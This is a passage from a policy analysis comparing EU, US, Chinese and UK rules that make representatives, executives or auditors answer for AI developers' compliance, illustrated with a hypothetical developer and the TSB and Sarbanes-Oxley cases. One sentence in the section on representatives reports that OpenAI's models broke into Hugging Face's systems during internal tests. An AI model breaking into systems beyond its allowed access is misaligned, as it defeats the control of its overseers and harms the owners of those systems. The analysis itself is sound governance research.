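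None of the leading developers seems to have announced an EU representative for its general-purpose models. They may well have appointed one without saying so, since Article 54 requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request but does not require anyone to publish its name. A developer could also argue that it needs no representative because its Irish subsidiary is the provider. The lack of publicity matters less to the AI Office than to a journalist or an injured user, who cannot contact a representative without knowing who it is.

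The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that sells representative services, and so has an interest in companies taking the requests seriously. No provider seems to have been fined yet for failing to appoint a representative.

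### Messenger or check?

Suppose Halden appoints a small law firm in Dublin. Before the release, the firm receives the technical documentation, which includes the final cyberattack test. It does not receive Petra Nowak's warning about the size of that test, because the documentation has to describe the tests and their results but not arguments among the staff. The firm finds the documentation complete. Eight months later, after the attack on the hospital, the AI Office requests the documentation from the firm and receives it within days. The firm has done its job, but it had no influence on Mara Lind's decision.

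Now suppose the file contains no cyberattack test, although the law requires Halden to assess that risk. The firm has reason to think that Halden is breaking the Act, so it must resign and tell the AI Office. If it resigns the day before the launch, Halden cannot lawfully place the model on the EU market until it finds another representative. The firm cannot forbid the release, but its resignation can delay the EU launch and alert the AI Office, which can do more. Halden could still release the model elsewhere, use it internally, or hire a less careful firm the following week.

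The duty to resign therefore makes the European representative a weak check, whereas the Korean one mostly passes on messages and looks over the paperwork. The European check depends on the representative learning of a breach and being willing to act on it, and neither seems likely in the hardest cases. A law firm may not be able to tell a good safety test from a bad one, and it loses a client if it reports a breach. A subsidiary may know more, but its managers would have to give up its role as representative and report their own employer.

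The early warning also depends on the developer telling its representative about problems. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A representative who works from the documentation of released models would probably not have known about those tests.

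Resignation is also a blunt way to raise a concern. The regulator learns of the breach just as it loses its local contact. Article 54 has no rules for handing the file to a successor, whereas the Medical Devices Regulation covers the transfer of documents and the handling of complaints that reach the old representative. A representative who only suspects a breach may prefer to stay silent, since reporting it means giving up the client.

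A better rule would let the representative write to the developer about its concern, with a copy to the AI Office, and require it to resign only if the developer does not correct the problem. In the Halden example, the Dublin firm could then have asked about the missing test when the launch was still weeks away and Lind had time to order one. Some developers would respond by telling their representatives as little as possible. But the Act already obliges developers to enable the representative to do its work, so the representative could report an evasive answer too.

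## Which laws make a senior officer answer for an AI developer's compliance?

The Dublin law firm could report Halden but couldn't make it run a larger test, which an executive could have done. California and New York both tried to make a senior person inside the developer responsible for obeying the law, but California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York replaced its version about three months after enacting it. American state laws on the most capable models now fine only the company. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility among executives in more detail, and China requires developers to name a responsible person in their filings, but neither sets a penalty for the individual.

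### The oath in SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). As amended on 5 June, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It required developers of these models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with its safety rules. The chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" had to sign the certification.

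In California, a person commits perjury by knowingly making a false statement about something important, under oath or in a declaration like this one. Perjury carries a sentence of two to four years in prison, so an officer could have gone to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate, though not for an honest mistake. American chief executives already sign a similar certificate about their companies' accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

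The certificate had to describe the dangerous abilities that the model had or might have, give the results of the tests for them, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it. This last requirement is unusual, and it matters because an officer who only has to certify that staff followed the procedures can sign without considering whether the procedures work. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates each year and published a summary of its findings.

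The June text also required two other certificates under penalty of perjury, but it did not specify who had to sign them. A developer would have filed one within 30 days of putting a model into wide use. It would have filed the other if it claimed before training that a model was exempt because it would not come close to having dangerous abilities. An exempt model would have needed no annual certificate, so a company whose executives did not want to swear to one would have had a reason to claim the exemption. If the claim was wrong, a developer that had acted in good faith could have avoided a breach by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and no longer operating the model.

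By June the drafters had already made the certificate easier to sign. Under the earlier wording, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was dangerous. The June amendments changed this to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. They made the same change to the tests in the safety protocol, which the annual certificate also covered. Safety tests only look for dangers that the testers thought of, so few careful engineers would swear, when a false answer could mean prison, that they had excluded the possibility that a model was dangerous.

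### The statement that replaced it

Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August, after opponents warned that developers could go to jail, and the California Legislature passed the bill without it at the end of the month. An officer of the same rank still had to sign a document every year, but it was now a "statement of compliance" for the state's attorney general. The final version also dropped the Frontier Model Division and its published summaries, and changed the main safety duty to "reasonable care", which is even easier to meet.

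The new statement was more demanding in one respect, because it had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the tests that supported the statement, and contact details for any outsiders the officer relied on. This requirement addresses a weakness of the oath. Perjury law punishes only people who know that what they are signing is false, so it gives an officer a reason not to check whether the statement is true.

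Halden's chief technology officer, for example, might never have heard of Petra Nowak's warning that a hundred test requests were too few, and so could have sworn the June certificate honestly. Under the August text, the same officer would have had to tell the attorney general that they had read a four-page summary and spoken to nobody on the testing team, so an investigator would have known what to ask.

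The August text set no penalty for the officer, even for a false statement, though other laws might have applied. The attorney general could have sued the developer for a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Outside auditors, unlike the officer, could have been fined under the bill for breaking its rules intentionally or recklessly.

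If California had to drop one of the two, the oath was probably the better choice. Much of what matters about a frontier model is uncertain, and a prosecutor enforcing the oath would have had to prove what the officer knew. A record of what the officer read is useful in every investigation, even if nobody lied. Without the oath, however, the officer still had to answer for the developer's compliance, but any punishment would have fallen on the company.

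The August text also required developers to designate senior personnel to be responsible for compliance. From 2026, an independent auditor would have assessed the "designation and empowerment" of those personnel every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use. None of the three state laws on frontier AI enacted since then requires the officer's signature, though the wording about senior personnel has reappeared.

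### New York's senior personnel

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. Among other things, the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

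This requirement appeared only in a definition, but it was binding. A protocol that designated nobody would not have met the definition, so a developer that deployed a model under such a protocol would have broken the Act. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same amounts that SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million training run.

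The people designated would have been compliance officers. They would not have needed authority over a release or had to sign anything. The public might never have learned who they were, because the developer could have redacted the published protocol to protect employees' privacy. The attorney general could have demanded a nearly unredacted copy.

An amendment removed the requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated it with legislators and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaces the whole December article with one that does not mention senior personnel. The new article instead requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it handles "instituting internal governance practices"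 to make sure it carries out its safety processes. A committee with no named members could be such a practice.

The original requirement may briefly have been in force. The December text was due to take effect about 19 March, 90 days after enactment, and Hochul signed the replacement eight days later. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that appointed someone to prepare for the December version can now abolish the post without breaking the RAISE Act.

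The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only large frontier developers, now defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million, can be fined. The attorney general must sue to impose a fine, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue. It also expressly allows a developer to argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for the harm.

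#### Three people to contact

New York will still require each large frontier developer to name a first, second and third point of contact, who are responsible for receiving official inquiries. The developer must name them in a disclosure statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every two years, or sooner if the details change. Their role is similar to that of a foreign company's representative in South Korea, but even more limited, because they do not have to check any documents. The office will not publish their details.

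A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The office will therefore know who owns the company and whom to contact, but not necessarily who is in charge of safety.

A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenues above $500 million. The Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

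The office could ask for more without new legislation, because the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It could presumably ask who is responsible for the safety framework and whether that person can stop a release. The department's cybersecurity rules already go further, requiring a bank or insurer to file a yearly notice about its compliance, signed by its highest-ranking executive and its head of information security. It is less clear that the office could demand such a signature from AI developers. The RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements, but a developer might argue in court that a personal certificate is neither.

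### What California requires now

SB 53, which Goodwin describes as the milder successor to SB 1047, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. The ninth is internal governance, and New York later used almost the same wording. The California law does not name an officer, require a signature or mention senior personnel. New York's version is slightly firmer because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, rather than just how it "approaches" them.

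The fourth subject is closer to sign-off. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". New York and Illinois have the same clause. The clause covers a developer's use of its own models in research, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly does not cover. But it does not require a human to do the review or make the decision. A developer that let AI agents review the test results could presumably comply by describing that arrangement in its framework.

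SB 53 can still give legal force to a named role if the company creates one, because a large developer must obey its own framework. If Halden's framework reserves release decisions for the head of releases, and the chief executive releases a model over Mara Lind's refusal, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from Halden. But Halden decides whether to create the role at all, and could instead promise only "appropriate governance", which would be hard to violate. It can also abolish the role later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

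The law also makes it harder for senior people to claim ignorance. The company must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report serious dangers or violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. If Nowak had used this channel, Halden's directors would probably have seen her warning within three months. That might have been too late to affect the release, but they could not have said that nobody told them. Illinois has copied this rule, but New York's new article has no equivalent.

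SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out their frameworks, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. A company might therefore face a fine for announcing that its safety chief could block any release if the chief had no such power. A safety chief who repeated the claim in an interview would not face a fine under this law. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

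### Illinois and the auditor's signature

Illinois became the third state to legislate on frontier AI when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

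The framework clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's words on internal governance. Under the act, an auditor must also examine the company's internal controls and report on its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" to carry out the law's requirements. That phrase comes from SB 1047, but the Illinois act omits SB 1047's requirement that the developer designate such people.

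An auditor who finds that nobody is in charge must therefore report it, and within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The finding alone would not lead to a fine unless the developer had promised in its framework to put someone in charge. Pressure would come from customers, journalists and perhaps insurers who read the report, or from an attorney general who suspected other gaps.

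"Empowerment" is the more useful of the two words, because a company can easily designate a head of safety without giving that person any power. To judge whether they have any, an auditor would have to look at what happened the last few times they objected to something. Anthropic's published policy left SaferAI's graders unsure of its Responsible Scaling Officer's role, but an Illinois auditor should be able to find out, because they can see unredacted documents.

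The Act only partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. It can also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. None of the three state laws requires any other individual's signature, and the lead auditor does not work for the developer. The Act sets no fine for an auditor who signs carelessly, though SB 1047 would have. The Act's fines apply to the large developer, with the same $1 million and $3 million limits as in New York, and only the attorney general can seek them. Illinois also requires the developer to name three points of contact in a disclosure statement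 that it must renew every year.

#### What a federal law could replace

Wiley's lawyers note that the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation in place of separate state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois also has a provision that could remove the question about senior personnel even if Congress overrode no state law.

Under this provision of the Illinois Act, the state's emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance that are close enough to the Act. A developer that declares its intention to follow one of them counts as complying with the Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. To qualify, the federal rule must require incident reports and independent audits of how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require anyone to check whether senior people are in charge.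 If Congress required audits without that check, developers could probably avoid it by choosing the federal audit.

New York's narrower version of this provision covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so a developer that reports under a federal rule must still publish a framework and name its three contacts.

### Four responsibilities in the EU's Code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter covers internal responsibility in more detail than any of the American laws. Companies that sign it must define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at every level of the organisation, and must cover four functions. The Code gives examples of suitable people, and a company meets the commitment if it follows the pattern in the table.

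| Function | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A risk or audit committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with narrower duties for the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners manage risk and checking that they do | A chief risk officer, or another executive who does not run research or products |
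| Assurance | Telling the board or an independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Banks use a similar division, often called "three lines of defence", in which executives own the risks that their work creates. Halden's head of product, who argued that 3 failures were as good as 2, would own part of the risk of the model he wanted to release. That would stop him from treating safety as another department's problem. The executive who monitors him must have no responsibility for research or products, which gives that person some of the independence that a decision owner usually lacks.

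The Code does not specify what happens when the monitoring executive and the owner disagree. The monitoring executive need not have a veto, and the owner's authority may depend entirely on the chief executive. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member instead of a committee. Signatories also commit to giving the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An American developer could satisfy the governance clause in its own state's law without promising any of these resources.

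#### The decision to proceed

Signatories must set criteria in advance, with a margin for error, for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They may go ahead with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it only if the risks meet those criteria. If the risks do not meet them, or soon will not, signatories must act before proceeding, for example by strengthening safeguards and reassessing the model, or by restricting or withdrawing it.

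This is the nearest thing in European rules to a sign-off on a frontier model, and it starts during development, but the Code does not require an identified person to record the approval. The company must, however, send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong, and how it decided to proceed, including whether any outsiders influenced the decision. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market. If Halden's account of the decision did not mention Lind, an official could ask who had approved the release, and Halden would find it awkward to say that no specific person had.

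#### Who signed, and what signing does

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta must still obey the Act. Until a harmonised standard for these models exists, signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its legal duties, though not the formal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would bring. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act itself, and takes the provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

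The fine falls on the provider, as it does in America, so a head of research who was responsible for a risk and ignored it would face no penalty from the Commission. The EU maximum is much larger, though. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit of 3 per cent is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois. A board might well dismiss an executive over a fine of that size, but the law would not require it to.

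### China's person responsible for algorithm security

China has required companies to name a responsible person for longer than any of these governments has, although its rules first covered news feeds and video recommendations. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation for Internet Information Services, which took effect on 1 March 2022. They make the provider responsible for the security of its algorithms. It must set up systems for reviewing them, assessing their ethics and responding to incidents, and employ enough specialist staff to run those systems.

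Under the Provisions, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of starting the service. China's 2023 rules on generative AI extended this duty to public chatbots of the same kind, which in practice means the main ones. The Provisions list what the filing must contain, including the type of algorithm and the company's own security assessment, but the list does not include a responsible person. That requirement comes from the regulator's online filing form, where the company must identify a person responsible for algorithm security (算法安全责任人) and give their contact details.

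China requires a company to update its filing within ten working days of a change, which should include the departure of the person it named. This makes the Chinese requirement more concrete than California's or the EU Code's, because an official investigating a chatbot can look up one individual and call them. The published register lists the company and the algorithm but not the person, so the public cannot do the same.

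The Provisions do not set the person's rank or give them any power inside the company, such as the power to delay a launch. The person may therefore be a compliance officer, or simply a contact, with no part in the decision to release the model. Because the filing deadline falls after the service has started, the regulator may learn the person's name only once the model is in use.

Penalties under the Provisions are small and fall on the provider. The regulator can issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). A company that lies in its filing faces the same range of fines. The Provisions set no separate penalty for the person named, but other Chinese laws can penalize individuals. The Cybersecurity Law also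 requires companies to appoint someone responsible for network security, and it allows the authorities to fine the managers directly responsible for certain failures. A named person could therefore be at risk if a fault in the algorithm also breached that law.

### Who risks what

Only the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have penalized an officer personally, and it never became law. Under the other rules, it is mostly up to the employer whether to dismiss a responsible executive, cut their bonus or do nothing. The last column of the table covers only penalties in the rules themselves, but general laws on fraud or false statements could still apply.

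| Jurisdiction and rule | Status | Who is named | What they must do | What happens to them personally if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Proposed, later amended | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury | Prosecution for a knowingly false certificate |
| California, SB 1047, August 2024 | Passed, then vetoed | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Sign a yearly statement and describe how they checked it | Nothing |
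| New York, RAISE Act, December 2025 | Enacted, then replaced | "Senior personnel" whom the developer chooses | Ensure compliance | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Three points of contact | Receive official inquiries | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Does not apply | Nothing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Three points of contact, and from 2028 a lead auditor | Receive official inquiries; certify the audit | Nothing |
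| EU, Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | Executives and a board body, by role | Oversee, own, monitor or check systemic risks | Nothing |
| China, algorithm filing | In force | A person responsible for algorithm security | Take responsibility for the algorithm's security | Nothing under the Provisions, but possible fines under the Cybersecurity Law |

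## What has personal responsibility achieved in other industries?

British regulators can fine a bank's senior managers personally, and an American chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. No frontier AI law in force imposes similar penalties on executives for a safety failure. Experience in finance suggests that personal responsibility changes what executives check and sign. There is much less evidence that it reduces harm, and most of the praise and criticism is based on companies' own opinions. The closest parallel to approving an AI model is in medicines, where a named specialist must certify each batch before the manufacturer can sell it.

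### Britain's senior managers

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had escaped punishment by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most of the financial sector.

Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm normally needs their approval before it appoints a senior manager. It must also give them a statement of responsibilities, listing the parts of the business the manager answers for. Below that level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could do significant harm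 are fit for their jobs.

The regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity involved at the time, and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but changed the law before that part took effect. The firm is not allowed to pay the manager's fine.

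### TSB's chief information officer

Over a weekend in April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers' accounts to a new computer system. The data transferred correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

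The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) starts from Abarca's statement of responsibilities, which put him in charge of designing and managing the migration. He also owned the risk, in TSB's risk register, that the migration would disrupt the bank. He was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the supplier that built and ran the new system. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent company, and Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB.

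About two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on confirmations from its own suppliers. Some of these confirmations had not yet arrived, and the suppliers had attached caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the confirmations critically. In a memo recommending that the migration go ahead, he attested in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on its letter. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers.

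The PRA decided that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions and that Abarca had relied on it too heavily. He already had reason for doubt, because the few services moved to the new system early had run into trouble, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

Abarca had played a major part in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he believed TSB would not move until it was ready. His mistake was to pass on somebody else's assurance without testing it, and the approver of an AI model could easily do the same. Suppose agents at Halden report that the model's safeguards are ready, that the tests in two languages "should pass", and that a supplier has confirmed that its misuse filter works. If Mara Lind signs on that basis, an investigator using the PRA's approach would ask which of these statements described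 finished work, whether she had read the supplier's caveats, and whether Halden had reassessed the agents after their earlier errors.

The fine was a slow and small punishment, coming five years after the failure and at about one six-hundredth the size of the bank's. The regulators do not seem to have fined anyone else at TSB, not even the chief executive, which looks somewhat like scapegoating.

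### Few fines and friendly surveys

According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, and 16 into other staff covered by the regime. Macfarlanes expected more fines within two years, but there have been few. In the best-known earlier case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Abarca's case, which concerned a failure to supervise rather than a personal act, is much closer to what a regulator would probably want to ask an AI executive about.

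The small number of fines is hard to interpret. Managers may be behaving better because they fear an investigation, or regulators may find it too difficult to prove that someone's steps were unreasonable.

Official evaluations have not settled whether the regime improved behaviour. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, nearly all the firms surveyed thought that behaviour had improved, but they were answering a regulator with power over them, and there was no group of similar British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Nobody seems to have measured whether banks with clearer statements of responsibilities have fewer failures.

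The current reform rests on the same kind of evidence, although the responses are less favourable. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes that several of the legal requirements do not improve governance or conduct. It draws on ten years of experience and on 58 consultation responses, many of them from banks, insurers and their trade associations. Large firms complained that they had to carry out thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the resulting certificate a formality. The firms are well placed to know what the paperwork costs, but they also have an interest in reducing it.

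The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden. The FCA's *PS26/6* made the first, smaller changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026. The larger ones need an act of Parliament, which the government announced in the King's Speech on 13 May, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*. The act would remove the annual certificates from legislation, and would let firms appoint some senior managers after their own checks and simply notify the regulator. It would also let the regulators decide how detailed the statements of responsibilities should be. Senior managers would remain personally responsible for their areas.

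The most useful finding for AI companies is that few respondents objected to making a small number of senior people answer for defined areas, while many objected to certifying everyone beneath them. A law for frontier developers could cover only the people responsible for critical decisions, perhaps ten in each company, and leave out the thousands of engineers.

Recruitment might still be a problem. Several firms told the Treasury that individual accountability deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Most frontier developers are American, and few people are qualified to judge a frontier model, so a job that carried personal liability might be hard to fill. But the firms' complaints don't show how many good candidates turned a job down.

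### Why there is no senior manager for AI

In 2022 the British regulators asked whether each firm should have to make one senior manager responsible for AI. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises the 54 responses. Several respondents said a firm might use AI in too many ways for one person to oversee. Many wanted the people who ran each part of the business to remain accountable for the AI in it, and two feared that the new responsibility would overburden the chief operations officer, who would probably have received it. But some respondents thought a named person would give firms a real incentive to oversee AI, and two liked the idea of a single contact for regulators.

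The regulators created no such role. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) gives the example of retail lending, where the senior manager responsible for lending decisions is also responsible for the AI that helps make them, even if nobody asked that manager to take it on. This seems right for a bank, because a head of AI might know how a credit model works, but the head of lending knows which customers the model might treat unfairly and can stop using it.

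According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2024), the FCA considers that the heads of operations and risk are also responsible for technology systems, including AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a business manager could escape blame by pointing to these colleagues. Overlapping duties make it less likely that nobody is responsible for a risk, but they also give each manager someone else to blame.

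What counts as reasonable steps is much less clear when the decision comes from an AI system. Most respondents in 2023 wanted practical guidance on this, and in January 2026 a committee of MPs recommended that the FCA publish some by the end of the year, as Linklaters reports. On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Governance and accountability was one of the guidance's three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). By November, a lawyer was complaining that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

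AI agents have not changed who is responsible. On 24 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out the FCA's expectations of firms that use agents and of the technology companies that supply them. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA had also commissioned, left the senior managers' rules unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes from the review that checking a system when it goes live will no longer be enough, and that firms should monitor its results continuously and be able to show what steps their senior managers took. Under that standard, Lind's responsibility for a release would continue after she signed.

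All of this applies to financial firms that use AI. It does not cover Anthropic or OpenAI as developers, and copying it for them would raise three difficulties.

Splitting responsibility by business area works in a bank because AI is a tool that each area uses. At a frontier developer, AI is the whole business, so a law would have to divide responsibility differently, for example between training, security, internal use and release. The critical decisions that Pistillo and colleagues list would be a reasonable starting point.

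The British regulators can also vet managers because a bank needs their permission to operate. A frontier developer needs no licence in California or the EU, so a regulator there has no licence to withhold. If a government did want vetting, it need not be slow. The FCA decided 94.7 per cent of applications within two months in its latest published quarter.

The last difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. The PRA judged Abarca against the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position, and hundreds of firms employ someone in a comparable job. Only about a dozen companies train frontier models, and they disagree about how much testing is enough. If none of them tested a model in more than two languages, a manager who also stopped at two could argue that this was reasonable. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum itself to keep the industry's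 habits from becoming the standard.

### What American executives certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, relies on signatures. The chief executive and the chief financial officer of every company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, must sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. Under section 302 of the Act, they certify that:

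- they have reviewed the report, and as far as they know it contains no materially false or misleading statement
- the accounts fairly present the company's finances in all material respects
- they are responsible for the controls that bring important information to their attention, and have recently evaluated whether those controls work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers.

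The last two points make it risky for executives to avoid finding out about problems, because an executive who has just certified that the company's warning system works cannot so easily claim that no warning arrived.

Section 906 adds the criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. For wilful false certification, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. In many companies the two executives protect themselves by asking division heads to sign similar statements, and those managers ask their own staff to do the same. This can reveal problems that nobody would otherwise have mentioned, but managers may also sign without checking because they assume that their staff have done so.

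### How investors and accountants reacted

In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate, most of them by 14 August. If investors learned something new from the oaths, share prices should have moved when executives signed or failed to sign.

Two studies of how share prices responded to certification reached different results. Beverly Hirtle (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 42 bank holding companies. Shares in those that certified before the deadline rose about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on the day they certified, after adjusting for market movements, and the gains were larger for banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to read. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) looked at companies across all industries and found that share prices did not react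 to certification. Even the shares of companies that missed the deadline did not move unusually, perhaps because investors already knew which companies had trouble with their accounts.

Both findings could be correct. Banks are unusually opaque because outsiders cannot see the quality of their loans, so an oath from a bank's chief executive may carry more information than one from a supermarket's. Frontier developers are at least as opaque as banks. But 42 banks are a small sample, and a share might gain half a per cent on an ordinary day, so this is weak support for an oath about AI safety. Share prices also reflect only what investors believed, and a worthless oath could have reassured them too.

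A study of the accounts themselves is more informative. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) compared two ways in which managers make their profits look better. One is to adjust accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. The other is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. After the Act, managers used the first method less and the second more. The Act changed many things at once, including the rules for auditors, so neither change can be attributed to the certificates alone.

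The shift is still a warning for AI, because the executives seem to have moved from a method that certification could detect to one that was legal and perhaps more damaging to the company. If an AI executive had to certify that a model complied with fewer than 2 in 100 dangerous requests, the company could make the certificate true either by making the model safer or by testing it on requests it was already good at refusing.

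### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its profits by around $2.7 billion. In 2003 he became the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with certifying false accounts. All five people who had served as the company's chief financial officer pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had run the fraud, deceived him, and were now blaming him to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

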